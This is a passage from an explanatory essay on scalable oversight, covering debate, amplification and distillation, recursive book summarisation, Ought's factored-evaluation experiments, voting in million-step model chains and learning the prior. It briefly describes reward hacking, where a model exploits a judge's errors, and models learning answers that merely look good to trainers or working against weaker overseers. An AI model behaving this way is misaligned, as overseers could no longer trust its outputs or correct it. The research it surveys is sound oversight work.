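# Can debate and amplification work at realistic scale? Searching very large spaces of long outputs with human feedback

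## Why the size of the search matters for human oversight

Scalable oversight is the part of AI safety research that looks for ways a weaker supervisor can give accurate feedback to a stronger AI system. The supervisor, usually a person and sometimes a smaller model, is called the judge because its verdict supplies the reward, the score that training pushes a system to increase. The outputs are mostly texts, and they have grown long. In 2026 a language model can write a hundred-page policy review, or a proof that specialists need weeks to follow.

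Anyone can rate such a text, but the rating may be a poor measure of its quality. *Empirical Progress on Debate* (Michael, 2024) gives the example of a big report on public policy or a scientific experiment. A reader who does not understand the science cannot tell whether the report is correct or how to improve it. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) calls such tasks "beyond human scale" and includes economic policy and the security of a large computer network among its examples. A person might judge the results years later, for instance by looking at economic growth, but feedback that slow is very hard to train on. Developers therefore tend to use a quick proxy such as user satisfaction, and a model trained hard on the proxy may learn to make results look good even when they are not.

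### Four ways to train on human judgement

The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a model produces outputs and people say which ones they prefer. Since people are too slow to grade every attempt, a second network, the reward predictor, learns to imitate their preferences, and the main model is trained to score well on its predictions. This suits tasks that people cannot perform but can recognise when they are done well. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) gives the example of a robot's backflip. Few people could steer the joints, but anybody can see whether the robot landed. The method fails when an answer contains a flaw too subtle for the person to notice.

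Debate, which Irving and colleagues proposed for those harder cases, is a training game in which two models argue before a judge and each earns its reward by winning. The proposer offers an answer and the critic attacks it, in short alternating statements. In the original version, both debaters begin by stating an answer. For example, when asked where to go on holiday, one debater says Alaska and the other says Bali. The first replies that the passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second responds that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge sees only this one line of argument, which is a single path through the tree of all possible arguments. Irving and colleagues hope that when both players are strong, one path is good evidence about the whole tree. After training, users can take the opening answer and skip the debate.

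In amplification, a person with a hard question splits it into subquestions, passes each one to a copy of the current model, and combines the answers. Suppose the person wants to know the largest risks in a hundred-page design document. They may only need to see how to split that question into smaller ones that each depend on a few pages, without reading the whole document.

Distillation trains a model to give directly the answer that a slower process, such as amplification, would give. This avoids the delay of running that process for every request. Christiano and colleagues run amplification and distillation together, training the model to imitate a person who is helped by copies of the model. As the model improves, so do the copies, which gives the model a better team to imitate. The finished model keeps none of amplification's tree of subquestions and may reach its answers in a quite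 different way.

### Counting the candidates

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. If it can choose from 100,000 tokens at each of 1,000 positions, or about two pages, there are 100,000^1,000 = 10^5000 possible texts. A training project can buy thousands of human verdicts, or millions with enough money. If all eight billion people alive each graded one text a second for a century, they would grade about 2.5 × 10^19 texts.

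Nearly all of those texts are gibberish, so the raw count overstates the difficulty. But even if a competent model had already cut the choice to two sensible tokens at each position, 2^1000 texts would remain, or roughly 10^301. *Playing Large Games with Oracles and AI Debate* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) similarly treats debate as a game in which a response of length n gives 2^n possible moves, with n in the hundreds or thousands.

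A search can be feasible even when the number of candidates is very large. Someone who could ask any yes-or-no question about the best text could identify it among 10^5000 candidates in about 16,600 questions, because each answer would halve the number remaining. Judging a finished text narrows the search much less, since the judgement directly rules out at most that one text. It rules out others only to the extent that the model generalises correctly from that text to them, and nobody has checked that generalisation. Much of the theory therefore counts human queries, where a query is one question to a person whose answer the method takes as correct.

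### Existence, finding and recognition

Optimism about debate can rest on any of three claims that people often confuse: that a winning honest strategy exists, that training can find it, and that the judge can recognise it. An example from Irving and colleagues shows how they differ. The proposer states how many prime numbers there are below 2^200, and how many of those are in the lower half. If the total is false, the count for at least one half must also be false, and the critic names that half. The proposer then splits that half in the same way. After 200 rounds a single number remains, and the judge checks whether it is prime.

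An honest proposer cannot lose this game. The judge only has to add, subtract and test one number to settle a claim about roughly 10^60 numbers. A theorem in the same paper extends the result, for ideal players, to a very large class of problems. So a winning strategy exists and the judge can recognise it, but finding it is much harder. The best counting method that Irving and colleagues cite would need roughly 2^100 steps here, or about forty thousand years on a machine doing 10^18 steps a second.

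Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) argue in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* that even if the proposer can win exactly when its answer is true, it does not follow that anyone can find the winning strategy. They also argue that earlier analyses mostly assumed debaters who already know how the judge decides. This criticism is fair, though Irving and colleagues did separate the two claims. Their central claim is that lying is harder than refuting a lie. They list as a further hope that self-play, in which a model trains against copies of itself, comes close to an equilibrium, where neither debater gains by changing strategy. Chen and colleagues avoid the problem by having their algorithms call a best-response oracle, an assumed procedure that returns the best reply to the opponent's play in a single step. They regard this as a natural model of access to an AI agent, which is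 generous because a real agent may not find the best reply.

In 2018, the evidence that self-play can find strong strategies came from board games. Irving and colleagues describe AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that taught itself Go, as a debate in which the rules of Go replace the human judge. Even a novice can count the score at the end. This comparison gave them confidence that debate could reach superhuman performance, but human judges, unlike the rules of Go, make mistakes. Lechner and colleagues prove that in some settings a few wrong verdicts inevitably lead to many more wrong answers.

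### Proofs that a machine can check

Mathematics in 2026 gives a newer and larger example of search with an exact judge. On 6 October, OpenAI published results from an unreleased model on 372 open problems, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026) describes the conjecture, roughly, as the claim that a problem about satisfying many constraints at once can be extremely hard even if a poor approximation is enough. The catalogue *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) gives the exact theorem. In plain terms, no efficient method can distinguish puzzles in which nearly all the constraints can be satisfied together from puzzles in which almost none can, unless a whole family of famously hard problems turns out to be easy.

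Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, reported the next day that people had understood almost none of the 372 proofs. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked towards this one for years, found that it used a strange recursive construction unlike the tools she knew. She called the paper "so horribly written that it's impossible to read it without AI help". A judge rating it on a first reading might well have marked it down. Although almost nobody could follow the argument, Aaronson was "pretty sure" that it is a proof because it had a certificate in Lean.

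Lean is a programming language for mathematics. The author, human or machine, writes a theorem and its proof as code, and the proof compiles only if every step follows. This means that nobody has to read the proof, but somebody still has to read the statement. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) shows why with a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false, because Lean's natural numbers include zero and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. The statement compiles, though no proof of it will. Of the 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code, Xena counts about 38 whose code does not state the paper's main theorem.

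The amount left for people to check varies a great deal. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, describe a 199-page paper on the Riemann zeta function whose formal statement takes nine lines. By contrast, the statement of the classification of finite simple groups, a vast theorem that the company Axiom has formalised, depends on around 5,600 lines of definitions. Xena's author had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked all the hardest ones. Four days after OpenAI's release, Leech and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet confirmed that its formal statements match the original problems.

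The search was inexpensive and the checking was fast. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result took as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, which Leech and colleagues put very roughly at $100 to $1,000. Translating proofs into Lean used to be the bottleneck. In *Autoformalization is now very easy*, Armstrong (2026) describes how he and his collaborators formalised a major theorem about fluid flow in about 48 hours, producing 414,000 lines of code. OpenAI's model attempted about 4,000 problems and failed on nine in ten, but where a checker like Lean is available, a failed proof wastes only computer time. OpenAI published summaries of the model's reasoning for just ten results, so outsiders cannot tell how much automatic checking guided the search. Checking does affect which outputs readers can trust. A sign error has since led OpenAI to retract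 three of the papers that came without Lean code.

Policy reports can't be checked mechanically, the way Lean checks mathematical proofs. Suppose an excellent judge approves every good report and only one bad report in a thousand, and one candidate in a million is good. In a search through a million candidates, the judge would then approve one good report and about a thousand bad ones. Training can make the proportion worse, since it steers the model towards whatever won approval before. When a model raises its score by exploiting the judge's errors instead of doing the task better, this is called reward hacking. Debate is supposed to help because the critic is rewarded for exposing the bad reports. How often critics succeed when the judge has limited time is an empirical question, and Michael expects that debate will need many people in the loop and about as much investment as RLHF already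 receives.

### Three ways to cut the search down

Amortised search means searching once, during training, so that the trained model can produce good outputs without searching again each time. AlphaZero's network, for example, trains on moves picked by a slow look-ahead search until it can propose strong moves without that search. Distillation applies the same idea to questions and answers. The training still needs a reliable source of good examples, and the network will also learn that source's mistakes.

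A restricted hypothesis class is a deliberately limited set of outputs, explanations or judges to search or learn within. If a model must build its plan from ten steps, each chosen from a list of 1,000 that engineers have approved, there are 10^30 possible plans instead of 10^5000 possible texts. Lechner and colleagues restrict the judge instead. Their debaters do not know the judge's decision rule, but they do know a class of rules that contains it. The risk is that the restricted set leaves out the best plan or the real judge's rule.

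Decomposition splits a task or claim into parts small enough for someone to check one by one, as when a reader tests each step of a calculation without following the whole. If a judge could rate every token of the two-page text on its own, there would be 1,000 × 100,000 = 10^8 things to rate. This is far fewer than the number of possible texts, because the possibilities for separate parts add up instead of multiplying. But texts can't always be judged part by part. A report can fail even though each paragraph passes, and some long arguments contain a flaw that neither side can find with reasonable effort. Such arguments, called obfuscated arguments, are the main threat to any method that relies on a critic to point out the flaw.

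Most proposals combine two or all three of these remedies, which makes them hard to compare by name alone. It helps to compare them on the same points: what the search ranges over, what does the searching, who judges the outputs, how many human queries and how much computing it uses, and what the researchers found. For the Unique Games proof, a language model searched over mathematical proofs. Lean checked the proof, but judging the statement was left to a human who can read Lean. OpenAI reports the resources used only as an average over the whole release. The result is a proof that Lean accepts.

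## Amplification: training a network to imitate a tree of subquestions

Policy reports have no equivalent of the proof checker Lean, so people have to judge them. In 2018, Christiano and colleagues proposed building these judgments from many small human decisions and training a network on the resulting judgments. This was the first worked proposal for amortised search in oversight.

Amplification approximates an ideal that alignment researchers call HCH, a recursive abbreviation of "humans consulting HCH". In HCH, a person answering a question can consult copies of themselves, each of which can consult more copies, without limit. Each copy works for a limited time, perhaps a day. Nobody can build this, and researchers disagree about how much it could do. For example, few people can learn calculus in a day, so a tree of beginners would have to work through advanced physics problems without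 any one of them understanding the physics.

### The training loop

The model learns to imitate an amplified system, which consists of a person and several copies of the model. Four processes run side by side:

1. A person takes a question, thinks of a useful subquestion and gets the model's answer to it. After a fixed number of subquestions, the person combines the answers into a reply. The system records every decision.
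2. A second network, the human predictor, learns from these records to choose subquestions and combine answers as the person would.
3. The predictor takes the person's place and answers many more questions with the help of the model.
4. The model trains on these questions and answers until it can give the answers directly.

At first the model answers at random, so the person gets no useful help and can answer only easy questions. The model learns those answers. With its help, the person can then answer slightly harder questions, and the model learns those answers too. Over time the person's role shifts from answering questions toward coordinating the model's work. OpenAI, where all three researchers worked, described the hoped-for result as "a totally automated system that can solve highly composite tasks".

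The person can't leave the loop, because nothing outside it defines a good answer the way the rules of Go define a win for AlphaZero. The only standard is how the person combines the answers to the subquestions, which involves value judgements such as how much disruption a new tram line is worth.

### What a training step costs

Suppose every question splits into ten subquestions and the tree goes five levels below the root. The tree then contains 1 + 10 + 100 + 1,000 + 10,000 + 100,000 = 111,111 questions. At ten minutes per question, one person would need about nine working years to answer them all.

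With a distilled model, one training step takes about eleven calls, ten to the model for the subanswers and one to the predictor to combine them. If the predictor also picks each subquestion in a separate call, as it did in 2018, the total is about twenty-one. Training never has to build the full tree, because the model's answers replace the levels further down. Once the model can imitate the person working alone, five rounds are enough in principle to reach the depth of the full tree.

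Training the model saves calls only if it is used often. If the model needs a million training examples, producing them takes 11 million calls, as many as 99 full trees. That is far too many to answer a single question, but it saves a lot of calls in a product with millions of users.

### The 2018 experiments

Christiano and colleagues tried the loop on five small algorithmic tasks, replacing the person with a script that splits each question by a fixed rule. The model receives a randomly generated structure, such as a shuffle of 64 items, and answers questions about it. For example, to find where an item ends up after 13 shuffles, the script generates two subquestions, first where the item is after six shuffles and then where six more would take it from there. The script then looks up the result of the last shuffle directly. Such lookups always return the correct answer.

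| Task | Question | How the script splits it | Calls to the script |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation powering | Where is an item after up to 63 shuffles? | Halve the number of shuffles and ask twice | 7,000 |
| Expression evaluation | What is the value of a variable defined from other variables? | Look up the definition and ask for the two variables in it | 6,000 |
| Union find | Which label belongs to the group containing this point? | Ask for a point on the way to the label, then ask about that point | 20,000 |
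| Shortest path | How many steps is it from one point to another? | Ask for the first step, then for the distance that remains | 24,000 |
| Wildcard search | What do the values matching a pattern such as 0\*\*1\*\* add up to? | Fill the first blank with 0, then with 1, and add | 10,000 |

The scripts for union find and shortest path are more complex than the table shows, and they use similar ideas. In shortest path, some subquestions are no easier than the original question. To find the first step of a route, the script queries the model for that same first step. It then gets a second suggestion, either by querying the model again or by picking a neighbouring point at random, and keeps whichever the model estimates is closer to the goal. The answers improve through repeated comparison, much as in a search.

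The baseline was ordinary supervised learning, in which a network trains on correct answers. Christiano and colleagues report that amplification solved the tasks "with at worst a modest slowdown" by comparison. They plot accuracy over training but give no final percentages. Amplification took modestly more training steps and about twice the computation per question, because it has to generate its own training answers. A second machine generated them in parallel, so the elapsed time was the same.

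The largest difference was in the number of examples. Supervised learning needed tens of millions of correct answers, while amplification needed between 6,000 and 24,000 calls to the script. If each call were a one-minute human query, 24,000 would take ten working weeks, and ten million would take more than eighty years. But the rules for splitting questions here fit into a few lines, which makes them easy to imitate. Christiano and colleagues expected realistic tasks to need many more examples, and perhaps a good language model as the predictor. Good language models are readily available in 2026, so the number of examples is the more serious worry.

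### What distillation can lose

The model can only match the tree if its training covers the subquestions as well as the questions that users care about. This was easy in 2018, when the subquestions came from the same family as the original questions. But a question about a transit system may lead to subquestions about interest rates, construction delays and bus timetables, and the designer has to make sure the model trains on all of them.

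The model must also be able to answer without the tree. A large team can add up 100,000 numbers exactly by dividing the list, but a network that has to output the total in one step will probably get it wrong, however many correct totals it has trained on. Other tasks are easier to learn whole than in parts. A network might learn to predict some property of a molecule directly from data, whereas a person who splits the question might ask for a quantum-mechanical simulation, which is much harder to learn. Even if splitting a task is always easier than solving it unaided, as Christiano and colleagues argue, the model still has to learn to answer the parts.

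Finally, a model that gives the right answers in training may use a different method from the intended one and give wrong answers to new questions. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) describes a version of amplification in which the person and copies of the model also inspect the model whenever its training target changes. This inspection helps only if they can recognise a problem in the model.

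### How errors pass from one round to the next

In the 2018 results for repeated shuffles, accuracy dropped slightly at each stage. The model was always less accurate than the amplified system it imitated. The amplified system was slightly less accurate at a given depth than the model was at the depth below, because it needed several correct subanswers to produce one correct answer. These losses stayed small because the script made no mistakes and accuracy on the easiest questions quickly approached 100%.

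Human judgement is less reliable than the script. A textbook from CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, calculates that if a model misbehaves 1% of the time and any single failure spoils the result, a result that combines ten of its decisions fails 9.6% of the time. On the same assumptions, combining ten of those results raises the failure rate to 63%, and a third round makes failure almost certain. For a tree with 100,000 questions at the bottom to succeed nine times in ten, each of those answers could fail only about once in a million times.

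Voting can reduce errors when models fail independently. If three models each fail 1% of the time, at least two of them fail together only about 0.03% of the time. An answer that combines ten such votes then fails about 0.3% of the time, still less often than a single model. But copies of one network tend to make the same mistakes, which voting can't correct.

In *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges*, Lee, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2025) measured how such errors accumulate. They trained small networks on easy problems with correct answers, then had each round's network label slightly harder problems for the next round. This setup tests repeated distillation on its own because it involves no person and no subquestions. When the numbers were written backwards, which makes carrying easier, networks trained on sums of up to 16 digits reached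 100 digits almost without error. In ordinary addition, performance collapsed after a few rounds. In multiplication, accuracy on pairs of six-digit numbers was 13.7% after seven rounds. Lee and colleagues call this pattern an "error avalanche". The networks also memorised their old mistakes, although after many rounds they could tolerate surprisingly many wrong labels. Random wrong answers did less harm than errors that resembled the network's own, such as dropped digits.

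Lee and colleagues stopped the avalanche of errors by training five networks separately and keeping only the answers on which at least four agreed. For five-digit by six-digit products, this raised the share of correct labels from 31% to 93.3%. With a second filter that removed suspiciously short answers, accuracy was nearly perfect up to nine digits by nine. Language models seem to benefit from voting too. In *Better, Faster* (2026), models trained on the majority answer among several attempts gained 6.14% on average, slightly less than with the true answers. A program can compare answers to all these problems because each has one right answer, but two good policy reports will never match word for word, so somebody would have to judge whether they agree.

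Oversight is harder if a model is actively working against its overseer. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, 2025) models a chain in which a trusted model oversees a stronger one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of the next. With a gap of 400 points in Elo, the chess rating system, the stronger player should win about ten games in eleven. At that gap, the estimated chance of successful oversight ranged from 9.4% to 51.7% across four games, and it fell further for stronger systems. None of the four games is amplification, but amplification also relies on each round's model to help supervise the next.

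### Tasks without a known split

In the 2018 tasks, the researchers knew how to divide each problem before training began. They acknowledge that the experiments "don't shed any light" on whether people can divide interesting real-world tasks. They give the example of comparing two designs for a transit system, which they divide into usefulness, cost and risks, and then into routes, capacity, construction, maintenance and so on. A person who forgets to ask about maintenance could get correct answers to every subquestion and still choose the wrong design. Dividing a problem can also leave a flaw that isn't visible in any single part, a problem that prover–estimator debate is meant to solve.

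Christiano and colleagues reply that the split doesn't need to be efficient as long as it helps at all. If ten copies together perform 10% better than one, the model has something to learn from. Human organisations outperform individuals in many fields, and the copies have the added advantages that they can work one after another and have no office politics. This is a good argument that a single round can help. Over many rounds, the gain from splitting also has to exceed the loss in distillation. If the team does 10% better than the model and distillation keeps 90% of the team's performance, the new model ends up at 99% of where the old one started. The comparison with organisations is also a little generous, since employees build up experience of a project over years and each copy starts afresh.

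Ought (2020), a research non-profit, tested people on a task with no scripted way to split it into subquestions. Participants evaluated arguments about film reviews one step at a time, and each saw only a small part of the whole. Without any of the supporting argument, they did no better than chance at telling true claims from false ones. With one or two levels of it, they beat chance across a range of settings. Ought described the analysis as exploratory and noted limitations in the method. The experiment involved no machine learning, so it supports the splitting half of the proposal but does not test distillation.

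*How to Train Your Long-Context Visual Document Model* (Veselka, 2026) comes closest to a full round on a language model. A fixed procedure extracts evidence from each page of a document separately, ranks the pages and answers from the best ones. Veselka ran this procedure with a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model and a version of it that had received extra pretraining, then trained the original model to give the resulting answers from the whole document at once. The trained model's average score on long visual documents rose by 3.2 points, but its scores on two tests of long plain text fell by 4.7 and 4.0 points.

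Veselka also compared split and unsplit answers more directly, using a larger model as the teacher. A student trained on page-by-page answers averaged 92.2 on a normalised scale, against 91.1 for a student whose teacher had read each document whole. Splitting therefore helped slightly on average, though it hurt on the benchmark most relevant to the study. Both students scored below the model they started from, which scored 94.2.

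Running more rounds does not guarantee further progress. In *Recursive Self-Improvement via On-Policy Distillation for Reasoning* (2026), a 14-billion-parameter model that repeatedly learned from itself went from 21% to 66% on competition mathematics in 30 training steps. By step 50 it had slipped to 65%, and its answers were about a quarter longer. That method does not split questions, and Veselka's splits them once, using a fixed procedure. Christiano and colleagues proposed having a person divide open-ended questions with the help of a model that improves from round to round, and neither method does this. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case of a frontier AI laboratory using scalable oversight protocols in production.

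## Summarising whole books by splitting them into parts

*Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2021) describes how an OpenAI team that included Christiano applied splitting to a task with no single right answer, three years after the amplification proposal. The team trained GPT-3 to summarise whole novels. GPT-3 could read only 2,048 tokens at a time, about four pages, while the training books averaged more than 100,000 words. Models in 2026 can read a whole novel at once, so nobody needs the method just to fit a book into the context window. The experiment is still instructive because the people who trained the model hadn't read the books.

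### How the procedure works

A fixed program cuts the book into roughly 200 passages of about 600 tokens each. The model summarises each one in at most 128 tokens. The program then joins ten to thirteen of these summaries, and the model summarises the result. This usually repeats for two more levels, until a single summary of at most 384 tokens covers the whole book. Each request also includes as many earlier summaries from the same level as will fit, as context for the story so far.

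One model handles every level, since each request is to shorten a text. It first learns to imitate summaries that paid labellers wrote, then goes through ordinary RLHF on each piece of the task, with the labellers comparing pairs of its own summaries. The reward for summarising a passage doesn't depend on how good the summary of the whole book is.

Labellers judge a summary only against the text that the model received. Above the bottom level, that text consists of other summaries, so a labeller should give high marks to a faithful summary even if the summaries it draws on are mistaken. Wu and colleagues found it more appealing to let labellers consult the book, with the lower summaries as an aid, but decided against it because their models could read only a little text at once and it would have made the labelling harder.

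The experiment covers only part of amplification. A program chooses the split, and there is no distillation, so every summary requires running the whole tree. Wu and colleagues note that a distilled model would have needed a much longer context and would have saved little computation because most of the work is at the bottom level.

### What the labels cost

A labeller took over twelve hours to read a book and another hour to summarise it. This was more than 50 times as long as one piece of the split task took. The labellers produced about 100,000 written summaries and comparisons, and could have summarised at most 2,000 whole books in the same time.

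Labellers took about 2.5 minutes to read a bottom-level passage, 4 minutes to write a summary of it, and 1.5 minutes to compare two summaries. They usually read a passage once and compared three summaries of it, which reduced the time per comparison to 1.8 minutes, including reading. A comparison carries far less information than a written summary, but past a certain point comparing was the better use of time. In a test with a smaller model, training on 10,000 written summaries and 10,000 comparisons gave better results than training on 20,000 written summaries. At half that scale, the two approaches gave about equal results.

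A model trained only on the first 6,000 to 8,000 or so tokens of each book, and on the first summary of summaries, did about as well on whole books as a model trained on every part of the tree. More training on the upper levels gave disappointing results, and the last large model was noticeably worse than the one before it. Wu and colleagues could not explain the drop. One possibility they suspected, which is relevant to any method of this kind, was that labellers agreed with each other less when the summaries they had to work from were less coherent. Mistakes lower down would then damage the human feedback higher up, as well as the summaries.

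### How the summaries compared with human ones

Wu and colleagues ran their final test on the 40 most popular books of 2020 on Goodreads, which were too recent to be in GPT-3's training data. Two labellers read each book, wrote their own summaries, and rated the model's summaries and each other's from 1 to 7. Over 5% of the best model's summaries scored 6 and over 15% scored 5, and some human summaries received the same scores. On average, the model's summaries scored well below the human ones. Its whole-book summaries also scored lower than its summaries at any single level of the tree, since the final summary contains errors from every level.

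The summaries often read like lists of events, and they also mixed up characters. One summary of Suzanne Redfearn's novel *In an Instant* scored 2. It begins with a camper crash that kills a girl called Mo, but two paragraphs later Mo is at a wedding, where she notices her mother standing alone. In the novel, Mo's best friend, Finn, dies and watches the others as a ghost. A summary of Barack Obama's memoir *A Promised Land* never mentions his presidency.

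Splitting books into parts caused some of the errors. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, somebody asks the main character for her hand, meaning for a dance. The rest of the chapter makes this clear, but the model saw only the passage and reported a marriage proposal. Such problems seem worse for fiction. The test set included only six non-fiction books, and the model's summaries of them ranked first, second, fourth, fifth, seventh and eleventh.

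### Ought's experiments with people

Wu and colleagues did not ask anyone to decide how to divide a book, but Ought had already tested whether people can divide hard problems themselves and whether others can solve the pieces without knowing the whole problem.

The earlier experiment, Relay, ran from September to November 2018. In it, 103 programmers took ten-minute turns at mathematical programming puzzles and passed their code and notes to someone new to the problem (Goldhaber and Evans, *Solving math problems by relay*). Ought (2018) imposed no structure because it wanted to see which strategies people would come up with. In 48 hours of work, the players started 40 puzzles and solved four. At an estimated 20 to 90 minutes per puzzle, one person working alone could have solved at least 32 in the same time. Goldhaber and Evans caution that the comparison was not rigorous and that players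 might improve with practice.

The longest chain ran to 41 people and failed. Its code contained one wrong line near the start of the calculation, which nobody found in ten minutes. A player later recalled that the most productive turns began with a clear next step, such as writing a fast test for whether a number is prime. Writing such a test takes no knowledge of the puzzle, but finding a bug often requires understanding both the puzzle and the code.

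In 2019 Ought moved on to software called Mosaic, in which each person sees one node in a tree of subtasks. Ought's experiment on film reviews tested whether people can check an argument this way. An expert read a review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that was very likely true or very likely false. The expert then supported the claim, even if it was false, with subclaims and short quotes, and a second expert added quotes against it. Each judge saw one step, and the claim passed only if the judges accepted every step.

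Ought collected 2,722 judgements on 49 claims. Judges were right 55% of the time when they saw the claim alone, 65% when they also saw quotes, and 69% when other judges checked subclaims as well. But Ought chose the thresholds for accepting a claim after seeing the data, and other thresholds lowered the 69% to as little as 55%. With the thresholds that gave 69%, the method accepted only one of 25 false claims but also rejected 14 of 24 true ones. For oversight, rejecting true claims is better than accepting false ones, but a supervisor who rejects most good work is not much use for training.

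Part of the trouble was that short quotes lose their context. For example, one false claim was that a film was about high-school activists, supported by quotes calling them "rich kids" and "slumming brats". The full review made clear that they were immature adults, one of them a college graduate, but no single short quote showed this. Judges also tended to overlook missing evidence. At one setting, they did so in eight of the nine false claims that passed.

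Ought planned to use larger trees and longer texts. In the only comment on Evans's post, *Update on Ought's experiments on factored evaluation of arguments*, the alignment writer Wei Dai described the results as not very conclusive and mentioned finding no later ones.

### Voting at every step

More recent experiments use language models in place of people, which makes far longer chains practical. The longest is in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025), which uses the Towers of Hanoi puzzle. The player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves.

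Each call to the model covers a single move. The prompt contains the winning strategy, the positions of the disks and the previous move, and the model returns the next move and the new positions. The system repeats the call until one answer is three votes ahead of every other. It discards replies that are badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens, because Meyerson and colleagues had noticed that rambling replies were more often wrong. With GPT-4.1 mini, a small model even in 2025, the system completed the puzzle without an error.

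The arithmetic shows why so few votes are enough. Suppose the model finds the right move with probability p, and that all its mistakes favour the same wrong move, which is the worst case. The chance that the right move is the first to lead by k votes is then

1 / (1 + ((1 − p) / p)^k).

If p is 99% and there is no voting, the system is expected to make a mistake after about 100 moves. Requiring a lead of three votes reduces the chance of a wrong move to about one in a million. Over a million moves, that still gives only a 34% chance of a perfect run, but a lead of four raises it to 99%. For a task a thousand times longer, a lead of six would be enough. The required lead grows with the logarithm of the number of steps, s, so the total computation grows as s × ln s, only slightly faster than the number of steps.

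This holds only when each call does very little. If each call had to produce a thousand moves, about one reply in 23,000 would get them all right, and the whole task would cost more than ten thousand times as much.

The puzzle also suits the method unusually well. The researchers supplied the strategy, the disk positions give the next call all the information it needs, and a program can check whether two answers match. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that a short piece of code would solve the puzzle. They also ran a small test on multiplication in which the model chose how to split the problem. With enough votes, it solved every five-digit problem and 95% of the six-digit ones.

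### Steps where the majority is wrong

In this system, agreement among samples replaces human judgment of the moves. This works only if the right answer is more common than any wrong one. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) states the condition as a success rate above one half at each step. Its own method instead relies on a check of each new step, which needs to be accurate only when all the earlier steps are correct.

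Even the Towers of Hanoi run came close to failing at one step. Step 10,241 took 18 rounds of votes before the right move won, because samples kept mistaking the bottom disk on one peg for the top one. If the right move had averaged only 40% of the votes, with the rest going to a single wrong move, more voting would have made it less likely to win. It would have won 23% of the time if a move needed a three-vote lead to win, and under 2% of the time if it needed a ten-vote lead.

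*LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) shows this happening in Checkers Jumping, a puzzle in which the player swaps two rows of pieces by sliding and jumping. OpenAI's o4-mini, choosing one move per call by vote, failed with more than 11 pieces a side, even though a game with 11 a side takes only 143 moves. It made almost no errors on most moves, but on a few it was wrong more than half the time, so extra votes only confirmed the mistake.

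The remedy restores some of the context that the split removed. When samples disagree about a move, the system has the model play eight moves ahead, from both the current position and the one before, and counts how many of these longer sequences support each move. A wrong move often leads to a contradiction a few moves later, which the model can then correct. With this method, o4-mini reached 13 pieces a side, or 195 moves. If all the samples make the same mistake, however, the system detects no disagreement and continues. Different models mostly failed on different moves, so mixing models may also help.

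### Which tasks survive a split

Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Divide and Conquer Work for Long Context LLM?*, distinguish three sources of loss, which are splitting the text, the model's errors on the parts, and merging the answers. The share of the ideal score that remains is the product of the fractions kept at each point, so a system that keeps 90% at each keeps 73% overall. Better models can reduce the errors on the parts and in the merging, but they can't recover information lost in the split.

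Finding the second-smallest number in a very long list splits well into parts. If each worker takes one part and reports its two smallest numbers, the second-smallest of all the reported numbers is always the right answer. No worker needs to see the other parts, and each report stays two numbers long however long the list gets. Reporting only the second-smallest number in each part can fail, because the two smallest numbers in the whole list may be in different parts. The right answer is then the smallest number in its part, so it is never reported.

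Splitting works poorly for a novel in which love or resentment builds up slowly. Wu and colleagues point out that each sign of the feeling may be too minor to include in a chapter summary, even if the feeling is a main theme of the book. The theme is then missing from the next level of summary too. Mysteries have a similar problem, because a detail in chapter two may not matter until chapter thirty.

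It helps to tell the model what to look for in each part. For each of 100 questions about stories, Wu and colleagues added the question to every request in the tree. The final text answered 29 of them correctly, compared with 10 for ordinary summaries. But each new question requires running the whole tree again, and somebody has to know the question in advance.

Summarising summaries remains one of the most popular methods for very long texts, according to *Context-Aware Hierarchical Merging for Long Document Summarization* (2025), but even the strongest models do not produce faithful summaries this way. Supplying relevant passages from the original text during merging made the summaries of Llama 3.1 models more faithful. Wu and colleagues had wanted to offer their labellers something similar.

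On long inputs, splitting can still be better than reading everything at once. Xu and colleagues found that weaker models working on separate chunks often beat a stronger model that had the full text, though they tested models from 2024, and newer ones may handle much longer texts before splitting helps. Splitting may also suit audits, where people can list in advance many of the things that might be wrong. *Detecting Research Sabotage with Debate & Slopvestigators* (Yudelson, Oza and colleagues, 2026) divided the audit of research code into narrow checks. This did better than a lone judge, but the difference was within noise, and debate added little.

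## Learning the prior: searching for an explanation too long to read

Labellers can check a summary against the text it came from, but much of what a language model learns has no single source to check. A model may learn from millions of examples that one approach usually works better than another, without learning any argument for it. Beth Barnes, who worked on debate at OpenAI, gave an example on the AI safety podcast AXRP. Two debaters disagree about whether to solve a physics problem with forces or with conservation of energy, and each can appeal only to what has worked before. To settle the disagreement, the judge would have to go back through the training data, and do so again whenever a similar claim came up.

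In *Learning the prior*, Christiano (2020) proposed going through the data once and writing down what can be learned from it. Training searches for a text, z, that people find plausible and that helps them predict cases with known answers. People then use z to judge new cases, and a network learns to imitate their judgements. Barnes later called this method imitative generalisation.

A prior is what someone believes before seeing the data. A neural network effectively has a prior, because its design and training make some patterns easier to learn than others. *Notes on Learning the Prior* (2022) explains why Christiano saw this as a safety problem. Suppose a network trains on questions whose answers people can check, then answers questions whose answers they can't. It may have learned to give the true answer, or whatever answer would look best to the people training it. Both policies do equally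 well in training, and Christiano argued that the second may be much simpler to learn.

### The objective

The search looks for the z with the highest value of

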